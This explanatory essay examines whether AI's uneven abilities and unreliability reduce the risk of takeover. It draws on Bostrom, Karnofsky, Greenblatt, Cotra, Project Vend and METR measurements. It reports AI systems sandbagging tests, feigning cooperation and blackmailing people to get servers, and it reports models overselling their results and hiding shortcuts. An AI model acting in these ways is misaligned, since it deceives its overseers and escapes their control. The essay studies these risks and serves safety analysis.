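# Uneven and unreliable AI: what it means for AI takeover scenarios

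## Uneven AI abilities and the takeover scenarios that did not foresee them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future against people's will. The best-known account of how this could happen is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In that account, by the time the AI tries to take over, it surpasses people at everything that matters for gaining power. By contrast, the AI systems that companies have built since then beat experts at some tasks, fail at others that most adults find easy, and make errors that accumulate over long tasks. Researchers disagree about what this difference means for the risk of a takeover.

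### The classic scenario

*Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarizes the four phases of his takeover scenario. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own intelligence, but people still do most of the work. The second begins when the program becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Each improvement helps it make the next, so its capability climbs steeply and it acquires whatever abilities it lacked at the start. In the third, the AI prepares covertly. It works out a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative, escapes from confinement if it has to, and gathers money, computing power and people or machines that can act for it in the physical world. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy and carries out the plan openly, perhaps starting by killing its human opponents.

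Bostrom calls the step from hiding to acting the "treacherous turn". An AI whose aims people would reject does best by behaving well while people can still shut it down, so testers should expect good behavior from safe and dangerous AIs alike. A dangerous AI might even fail some of the harder tests on purpose to avoid causing alarm. It drops the pretence when people can no longer stop it.

Bostrom did consider uneven AI. He wrote that a seed AI might resemble the stereotype of the computer nerd, strong at mathematics and programming but poor at politics and empathy. He treated this as a temporary stage, because an AI good enough at AI research could build the skills it lacked. He left open whether a system could go for long with only some of the six decisive abilities he lists, which include hacking and social manipulation. Nothing in the four phases corresponds to the years since, when AI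 systems came into wide use while excelling at some things and doing others badly.

The AI also needs different strengths in each phase. To improve itself, it must be very strong in one field, but it can make mistakes, since a failed experiment usually wastes little more than time. It needs a broader range of abilities towards the end, when governments, companies and armies will all try to stop it. *Superintelligence 8* explains that Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. But the AI does not need to surpass humans at every step. Bostrom retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI designs the parts of a microscopic machine, has commercial laboratories make them, and talks an unsuspecting person into putting them together. People already fool each other every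 day, and Bostrom reckons that only the scientific design in that plan is beyond human ability.

While an AI prepares covertly for a takeover, one mistake may be enough for its developers to switch it off. It has to behave well in every test, leave nothing suspicious in any log, and keep its story consistent for weeks or years. Bostrom assumes that an AI with superhuman strategic skill would not choose a plan that people today can already see would fail. This assumption addresses the quality of the plan, but not whether the AI can carry out thousands of steps without a blunder. That question hardly arises for an AI as capable as the one Bostrom had in mind.

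### Jaggedness

AI systems' strengths and weaknesses are spread very differently from people's, a pattern usually called jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, credit the term to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, which found that the line between tasks AI could and could not take over did not match what people perceived as easy or hard. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes a smooth line drawn through tasks that look about equally difficult to a person. The limit of what AI can do zigzags across that line, so some of these tasks are trivial for the AI while others next to them are out of its reach. Toner adds that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped popularize the term.

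The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made this observation in 1988. He noted that high-level reasoning takes a computer little computation compared with low-level perception, so a machine could outdo people at some demanding tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones. This is called Moravec's paradox. Toner gives an example from 2024 that fits it. That year's best models answered about half the questions on a PhD-level test but had trouble saying whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

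People's abilities are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues, who also propose an index of jaggedness, compare models with groups of people and count only departures from the usual human pattern. By this definition, a system is smooth if it is worse than people by the same margin at every task, or better by the same margin at every task. A jagged system could therefore match or beat people at everything, with a slight lead in one field and an enormous lead in another. Whether it could carry out a takeover depends on whether any of its weaker abilities falls short of what the plan requires.

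### Unevenness, unreliability and loss of the thread

Discussions of AI's weak spots often run together three problems that have different consequences.

Unevenness is a difference in ability between tasks. A system may reliably write good software but misread a simple diagram every time. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it can do. An unreliable system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, given the same instructions. Loss of coherence occurs during long tasks. Each step is within the system's ability, but over days or weeks it forgets what it decided, contradicts its earlier actions or drifts away from the goal.

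An AI with a stable weakness could in principle plan around it, for instance by paying a person to do what it cannot. An unreliable AI can benefit from repeated attempts if a failure is harmless and the AI can tell that it failed, but neither condition is likely to hold for an AI that is trying to keep a secret. Measures such as written notes, fixed procedures and supervision can help an AI that loses coherence, but they leave records that people can read.

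### Project Vend

*Project Vend*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a small 2025 experiment that shows all this in ordinary life. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers over the office chat, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Claudius had tools for keeping notes because the full history of the business was too long for the model to process at once.

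Claudius quickly found two sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, and it refused requests for dangerous material, but the business lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. An employee questioned the discount for Anthropic staff, since they were nearly all of the shop's customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was handing them out again within days.

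In the strangest episode, which began on March 31, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer and red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting with Anthropic's security team, where it supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not say what set this off or how the agent recovered. The company attributed many of the more mundane failures to missing tools, and it expected improvement.

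Much of that improvement came in the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes. Newer versions of Claude had a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost, and the agent had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. A second agent, added as chief executive, was less successful. This agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic observed that both ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which is a reason to doubt that copies of one AI can reliably catch each other's mistakes.

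Claudius remained seriously vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. One employee convinced it, with no evidence, that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and people had to take back control. In a trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked the agent into giving stock away. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the business finished more than $1,000 in the red.

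Andon Labs has since used AI agents to run larger premises, separately from Project Vend. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported in April that an agent named Luna had taken charge of hiring, stock, prices and suppliers at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with human attendants on the floor. By June there were also cafés. The lead agent at one of them advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held telephone interviews and made job offers, according to Fortune (2026). PYMNTS reports that a co-founder of Andon Labs said Luna had a better grasp of its finances than the earlier agents, which had kept buying when close to bankruptcy. Still, by September the shop's starting $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

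The loss on its own is weak evidence about AI, since many new shops with human managers lose money and Luna's text model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not Anthropic's strongest. It is more telling that, according to Slashdot, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. Platformer reported that in the same year another Anthropic model, not yet released, made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers, after an employee with no formal mathematical training asked it to.

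### Measuring how long a task AI can complete

Anecdotes like these are weak evidence of how often AI fails and on what size of task. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

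METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the human time for each of those tasks. It runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance is one half) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For illustration, if β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a hundredth of it.

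METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, but not 99%. Measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, though METR expects the trend to be similar. Evidence at this level of reliability would be most useful for judging takeover scenarios, because a secret plan with many steps would require very high reliability at each step. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the set of tasks it was then using.

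A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon does not apply to every kind of two-hour job, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of someone new to the project. A task counts as a thousand hours long only if its parts depend on one another, so a thousand one-hour problems in a row would not qualify.

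A 50% success rate can also reflect both unevenness and unreliability. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on a group of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results are unreliability in the strict sense. More attempts would have helped on those tasks, but probably not much on the ones it always failed.

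### Where opinions divide

Some people conclude that unreliability protects humanity for now, because a system that blunders cannot carry out a long, secret plan. Others reply that a few strong abilities would be enough for a takeover if the AI could work around its weaknesses. Many expect the gaps to close, perhaps because AI itself will do the necessary research, but Toner thinks AI may stay uneven in important ways even as it improves. Another view is that an unreliable agent is dangerous whether or not it plans to take power.

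These positions depend on the answers to more specific questions. Which abilities would a takeover need, and would it need all of them or only one of several? How quickly do errors add up over a long plan, and how many of them can an AI catch and repair? Do agents fail at random or in a consistent direction? Are the weak spots disappearing? How much can safety assessors infer from what a model cannot do? Would an AI that is misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) but still weak attempt a takeover too early, and if it failed, would people treat the attempt as a warning?

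## The view that unreliability protects people for now

AI systems that often make mistakes are poorly suited to seizing power, which some researchers and commentators find reassuring. A takeover like the one Bostrom describes is a long project involving many kinds of work, and each step where the AI might fail lowers its chance of completing the whole project.

Much of this work is also hard to check. An AI can run tests on a program, but it can't test whether a bribed official will stay quiet or whether a cover story will satisfy an auditor. It can't easily undo a mistake either. Claudius's shop survived the invented payment account, but an AI that sent one message about its plot to the wrong person might not get another chance.

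### Dependence on people

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a highly jagged AI, one with deep weaknesses alongside its strengths, may be a specialist that lacks the broad competence to carry out a plan spanning several fields. People then have to do what it cannot, and they will probably supervise it more closely as a result. The researchers conclude that such a system "arguably" poses a lower risk of autonomous loss of control than one with even abilities. They add that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on a single narrow skill. These acts require reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field together, so a rise in a model's weakest abilities may be a warning sign. This is a hypothesis, and Morris and colleagues call for experiments on how jaggedness relates to real-world risk.

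AIs' dependence on the physical economy gives this view more concrete support. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, described in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence what AI systems would have to do to survive if every human died. Just to keep running, they would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources. Cotra called AIs that could do all this "self-sufficient" and wrote that existing systems clearly lacked the necessary abilities. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

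Estimates of how long this dependence will last vary widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, has a median estimate of 50 years and puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. Lee points out that many of them do scattered jobs that are difficult to automate completely. If a machine can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the rest.

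Lee also doubts that AIs would have all the knowledge they needed, because some of it is unwritten. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more intelligent systems might work much of it out by trial and error.

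But an AI can need people's labor without needing their consent. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks, and could manipulate or coerce some people into building what the AIs lack. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. This might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though Lee hopes people would refuse.

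Cotra argues that once an AI needs help from only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. An AI's dependence on people protects them best while it needs help from a great many people who can tell what they are helping with. It protects them less if each helper sees only an ordinary job, such as restocking a refrigerator for an hourly fee.

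### Mowshowitz's judgement

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also counts unevenness as good news. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, asked the blogger Scott Alexander what evidence over the next 18 months would change his estimate of extinction risk. Mowshowitz wrote his own answer, which first listed how uneven AI capabilities turn out to be. He said more unevenness would lower the chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, and less would raise it.

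Mowshowitz put the chance of everyone dying, if anyone builds superintelligence soon, at between 60% and 90%. He also qualified his point about jaggedness by saying that the danger increases if AI is especially good at coding and AI research compared with its other abilities. He offered no detailed argument for either claim, but the qualification fits Bostrom's account, in which a program that is good enough at AI research builds the skills it lacks. The qualification also makes his point much less reassuring, because programming is one of the things that existing systems do best.

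### Would sloppy AIs make sloppy conspirators?

People discussed this view in more detail in 2026 under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April post by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Greenblatt had given long, difficult tasks to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He reported that they often skipped the harder parts, oversold the results and failed to mention their shortcuts, a tendency he calls apparent-success-seeking. He worries that AI companies will depend on systems like these for safety research, where people will struggle to tell good work from work that only looks good.

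One commenter found hope in this unreliability, arguing that any AI takeover would involve a large conspiracy among AI agents and that no conspiracy in history had succeeded with such careless members. Because almost nothing outside software is easy to check, the commenter reasoned, agents that fake work whenever they can would also fake their work for the conspiracy.

Some of Greenblatt's observations support this view. When he had AIs review the work of other AIs, the reviewers often believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. AIs this easily misled would have trouble finding out how their own takeover plan was going. When models had left a task unfinished, they also typically admitted it as soon as Greenblatt asked. That would be a serious handicap in a plot, although a model might be less forthcoming about a plot than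 about unfinished code.

Greenblatt replied that the takeover he had in mind would require AIs far more capable than today's. An AI that mainly wants to look successful may still try extremely hard, as current models already do on difficult tasks whose results are fairly easy to check. He described a future in which wildly superhuman AIs run everything, each would want to take over if it could, and people barely understand what is going on.

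The commenter objected that the phrase "sufficiently capable" was being used here in place of an argument. The commenter argued that becoming much better at easily checked work would not make AIs less sloppy at other work, and that AIs still worse than people at many hard-to-check tasks would not be running everything. The commenter's example was Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. Holmes was competent enough to keep up a complex deception for years, but it failed because the product never worked. The commenter asked why the sloppiness that spoils AI safety research would not also spoil a complicated takeover plan.

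According to Greenblatt, whether an AI's sloppiness would hamper a takeover attempt depends on where the sloppiness comes from. If the AI lacks the skill to do better, its takeover plan will suffer too. But if it can do the job well and is aiming at something else, such as a good score from whoever grades the work, it could do much better once it had its own reasons to succeed. Greenblatt thinks present systems are somewhere in between.

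Greenblatt said he was worried about a system that could run, without human help, all the research and manufacturing for a robot army much stronger than the conventional militaries of early 2026. Such an AI could not be generally sloppy. It might still do poor theoretical work on AI safety, because people can tell whether a robot army functions much more easily than they can judge a theory. He therefore regards bad safety research and takeover as largely separate dangers that arise at different levels of capability, though they may have the same underlying causes.

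The commenter did not accept that the two could be separated like this. AIs might well become superhuman at hard-to-check work, but by then they would no longer have the habit of faking it. Better training might remove the habit, or the AIs might develop something like a sense of shame towards one another. If the habit remained, they could not be trusted to handle even basic military purchasing, let alone equip a robot army. A buyer has to judge whether suppliers are honest and whether their goods will hold up in use, and other AIs might be trying to swindle it. The purchases could go wrong even if none of the conspirators considered stealing the money.

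The commenter has the stronger argument for systems like those Greenblatt tested. A takeover involves a lot of hard-to-check work, and an AI that fakes such work would probably ruin its own plan. Greenblatt does not really dispute this, since he places the danger in later systems that have largely overcome the problem.

He does show that poor safety research is weak evidence of what an AI could do on its own behalf. An employee who does the minimum at work may put a lot of effort into a project at home. This is less convincing for a conspiracy of many AIs, because each might find it easier to look useful to the others than to be useful. Greenblatt himself acknowledged that differences between the AIs' aims make the situation hard to predict. Neither of them had a measurement of how much of today's sloppiness comes from lack of skill.

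### How long the protection might last

Greenblatt does not expect the sloppiness he saw to last long in its present form. In the Redwood Research post, he gave it about a 70% chance of being greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance of being almost completely gone. These forecasts are for tasks as demanding for the models of that time as his tasks were for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar behavior was very likely to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, including those on which human experts often disagree. If he is right, unreliability will eventually protect people only to the extent that a takeover depends on such tasks.

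While it lasts, unreliability also makes good behavior easier to interpret. Greenblatt notes that if people were confident that AIs were too disorganized to plot without being caught, or unable to do enough of their reasoning out of sight, they could rule out that a well-behaved AI is merely waiting for an opportunity. Safety assessors reason similarly when they judge a model's risk to be low because of what it cannot do. Greenblatt thinks that before AIs fully automate AI research, they will probably gain forms of reasoning or memory that people cannot read, which would make this inference much weaker.

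The protection also depends on somebody noticing the blunders. In *Project Vend*, which was an experiment, Anthropic was looking for Claudius's mistakes. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes AIs only slightly better than people in the relevant fields, which a competent civilization would catch and contain but ours might not. A scenario can't establish how often real overseers would miss such a system, but this one identifies a gap in the reassuring view, since a poorly executed plot can still succeed if the people overseeing the AI are careless.

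The view applies only to the present and the near future. In an online discussion, *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?*, one participant found it encouraging that the first AIs to transform the economy could be "really dumb" in many ways. Another agreed that this was plausible but called it misleadingly encouraging, because most of the risk comes from the overwhelming superintelligences that would follow only a few years later. This objection is compatible with the view that unreliability protects people today, but the protection would then be useful mainly because it gives people time to prepare. Cotra argues in *Planned Obsolescence* that people should not wait for AI to become obviously self-sufficient before introducing safeguards, and that they can meanwhile watch for AIs taking steps toward self-sufficiency.

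The view also covers only deliberate takeover. An AI that could never carry out a secret plan can still cause accidents or help a criminal. People could also lose their influence gradually, by handing one decision after another to AI systems that have no plan to take power. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how AI agents researching how to prevent misalignment could, even without plotting, make systematic errors that their human supervisors miss. Developers might then trust a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment and release a misaligned AI.

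## The view that a few strong abilities would be enough

A plan that depends on many abilities can fail at the weakest of them, but several writers think an AI would have a way around its weak points. A very large number of AIs might make up for mediocre skill, or an AI with one outstanding ability might use it to gain the others.

### Karnofsky's headcount

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat all of humanity even if none of them was more capable than a skilled person. He asked only whether they could win if they worked together, not why they would want to.

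Karnofsky imagined a company that, around 2036, trains an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the company could use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies. He assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^30 operations would be enough for 10^16 seconds of work, or roughly 300 million years. The company could run about 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces.

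The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip, which might bring their number into the billions. People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need servers that people couldn't reach. Karnofsky suggested they might deceive, blackmail or win over people who would rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while faking signs of normal work. From there they could develop weapons and build robots until they were stronger than everyone else.

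Recent computing figures give a much smaller number of copies. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of that figure, pointed out that the company's largest models may still have taken more. Running a copy also takes less computing than Karnofsky assumed. In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. *Counting AGIs*, an essay comparing several such headcounts, describes one that treats ten tokens a second as a person's pace. The calculation below uses that pace.

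| | Karnofsky's assumptions for about 2036 | Figures from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train the AI | 10^30 | 10^26 |
| Operations per second for one copy | 10^14 | 1 to 6 × 10^12 |
| Copies the same computing could run for a year | about 300 million | about 0.5 to 3 million |

Karnofsky was writing about 2036, so the gap does not show he was wrong. The right-hand column also combines Anthropic's training figure with an estimate of OpenAI's running costs. In addition, the size of a training run has become a poor guide to how many copies of a model a company could run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware for running models can perform about 10^25 operations a day, which would match a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten days.

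Epoch AI estimated how many people it would take to match GPT-5's output, starting from the roughly 19 trillion tokens it thought the model produced each day. A person thinking for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which lowers the answer to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

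One reader asked Karnofsky whether the training hardware would be free afterwards, or whether the company would have to pay again to run the copies. He replied that a company with such an AI would easily find more money. The question is more pressing now because Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), and the chips are busy. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers. Millions of secret copies would have to displace research or paying work, and somebody would probably notice. However, an AI with money could look for computing at other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced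 developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

The first human-level AIs may also be expensive to run, because companies now improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if this takes 100 times as much computing, the same hardware can run only a hundredth as many copies. At first, such an AI might cost more than the people it could replace.

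For uneven AI, though, the size of the workforce matters less than Karnofsky's assumption about each worker. His AIs do not need superhuman skill, but they can do everything a remote worker can. Epoch AI's 7 million can do only the tasks that AI already handles. Seven million copies of Claudius would all make the same mistake of handing out discount codes when running a shop.

### Copying and speed

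Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI would not have to grow slowly into a rival civilization to be dangerous. They make this case in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Raising and training a person takes decades, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. Speech recognition and real-time 3D graphics required the most powerful computers for only a few years.

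Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a small civilization of AI minds already exists when a company releases a model and runs enough copies to meet demand. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running in August 2025, closer to the population of a small nation. They expect that once an AI could take over with a million copies, a million copies would soon be running. These AIs would not need their own industry at first, because they could use people's computers, factories, robots and DNA laboratories to build what they lacked.

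The copies could also think quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. That is at least as much thinking time as 50 million people have.

Companies already put large numbers of fast agents to work on hard problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) reports OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A single agent would have needed a century to work as many hours. But agents can try many ideas in mathematics and discard the failures because a computer can check a proof, and much of the work in a takeover can't be checked this way.

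Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on comparing copies of an AI with people, since they expect a superintelligence to be far more capable than any person. They also acknowledge that copies of today's AIs do not all work together. Their argument shows that a dangerous AI would soon have many copies, but not that copying an uneven AI would make it dangerous, because each copy would have the same weaknesses.

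### Do copies share the same blind spots?

A thousand advisers who tend to make the same mistakes are less useful than a thousand independent ones. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then N advisers are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) use this formula, borrowed from survey statistics, to measure teams of AI agents. If ρ stays fixed above zero, the team is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent advisers, however many join.

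Among AI models, ρ can be high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, forecasters as alike as these models would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, however many there were, while a human crowd could be equivalent to between three and ten. Copies of one model are probably more alike than these three models, which came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

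Discussion between copies of a model can remove the variety in their answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna had teams of up to 30 agents answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. On a hard multiple-choice test, 30 debating agents produced no more variety than one. On arithmetic word problems, 30 agents that reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's were equivalent to about six independent agents, but 30 that debated were equivalent to fewer than two. Changing how the agents communicated did not solve the problem, but mixing different models helped. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones.

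Most of these experiments used small models and had every agent answer the same exam questions. A takeover would also involve work that agents could divide up, such as searching a million programs for security holes. Adding more copies helps with that work even if they all reason the same way, but it helps much less when the plan depends on a judgment that they all get wrong.

An AI could try to make up for its weaknesses by recruiting models from other companies. This may become less useful, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. The recruits might also have different aims. When a reader asked why AIs would cooperate at all, Karnofsky said there was no clear answer, but he thought AIs developed in very similar ways had a reasonable chance of sharing goals. An AI planning a takeover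 could therefore rely most on copies of itself to cooperate, though they would also be the worst at catching its mistakes.

### Can a large group catch its own errors?

Under the right conditions, copies of an AI can correct one another's errors extremely well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. The researchers gave each move to separate AI agents and kept asking for answers until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

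If an agent gets a move right with probability p, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, a vote that requires a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If p is 99%, a single agent would probably make a mistake within about the first hundred moves. Requiring a lead of four votes cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million per move, which gives a 99% chance of completing all million moves without a mistake.

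By the same formula, if a shared blind spot leads most agents to prefer the same wrong answer, so that p is 40%, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a correct choice to about 16%, and more voting reduces it further. The researchers also supplied the steps in advance, whereas an AI attempting a takeover would have to work out its own and revise them when people reacted.

Some mistakes are easier for a second copy of a model to catch. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from someone else. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across models, and the researchers attributed it to the models failing to use knowledge they had. Giving the work to a fresh copy as if a stranger had written it could therefore help with careless slips. It would do little about mistakes that the model cannot recognize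 in anyone's work, and Greenblatt's AI reviewers often believed misleading write-ups by other AIs.

### Would strength in research bring other strengths?

Bostrom's seed AI fixes its weaknesses through AI research instead of working around them, and companies have taken steps in that direction. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems increasingly help build their successors.

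When AI speeds up one part of AI research, overall progress speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI tools made engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. METR has since reported a larger effect at Anthropic.

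Faster research might also leave some weaknesses in place. Forethought describes how AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, improved by playing against itself. It searched through many possible continuations before each move, and its developers then trained a new version to make similar choices without the search. Repeating this produced stronger players. The method works well for Go because the result of each game shows which choices were good, and mathematics and programming offer similarly clear tests. Negotiating with a hostile government or repairing a chip factory gives slower and more ambiguous feedback, so an AI researcher would find it harder to train a successor in those skills.

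Epoch AI suggests that AIs might get around this if millions of copies learned from their work in the real world and shared the results, which could let them pick up missing skills very quickly. Persuasion seems easier to learn this way than physical work, because AI systems already talk to people all the time, whereas a robot has to be in the right place and can break things. There is little direct evidence on whether strength in research carries over to either.

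An AI planning a takeover might also have to train a new model to fix a deep weakness. Training takes a lot of computing, which the company's staff could notice, and the AI would have to make sure that the new model shared its goals.

### Why uneven AI could be dangerous sooner

Mowshowitz claimed that more unevenness lowers the danger. One reader objected that an AI might need only a single superhuman ability, such as persuasion, hacking or some kind of engineering. If so, uneven AI would become dangerous earlier than AI that improved evenly, because its other skills would not have to catch up first.

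Suppose two AIs have the same average ability and improve at the same rate, but one is equally good at everything while the other is much better at hacking than at anything else. If hacking alone is enough for a takeover, the uneven AI becomes capable of one first, perhaps while it still misreads simple diagrams. If a takeover requires every ability on a long list, the uneven AI becomes capable of it later than the even one, because its weakest skill takes longer to reach the required level. Paid helpers or many copies of the AI could shorten that delay, but only for the skills they can replace.

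Another reader replied that nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. People might be reassured by an AI's poor scores on an ability that a takeover does not require, or the AI might be held back by a weakness that nobody has thought to measure.

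## The views that the gaps will close and that they will last

How much unreliability protects people depends on how long AI stays uneven. If the weak spots disappear within a few years, people gain only a little time, and after that an AI seeking power no longer has to work around them. Some forecasters expect the weak spots to disappear soon, while others think AI will keep improving for years and still be bad at things that matter.

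### From preschooler to remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for smooth progress in June 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He rated OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) as roughly equal to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

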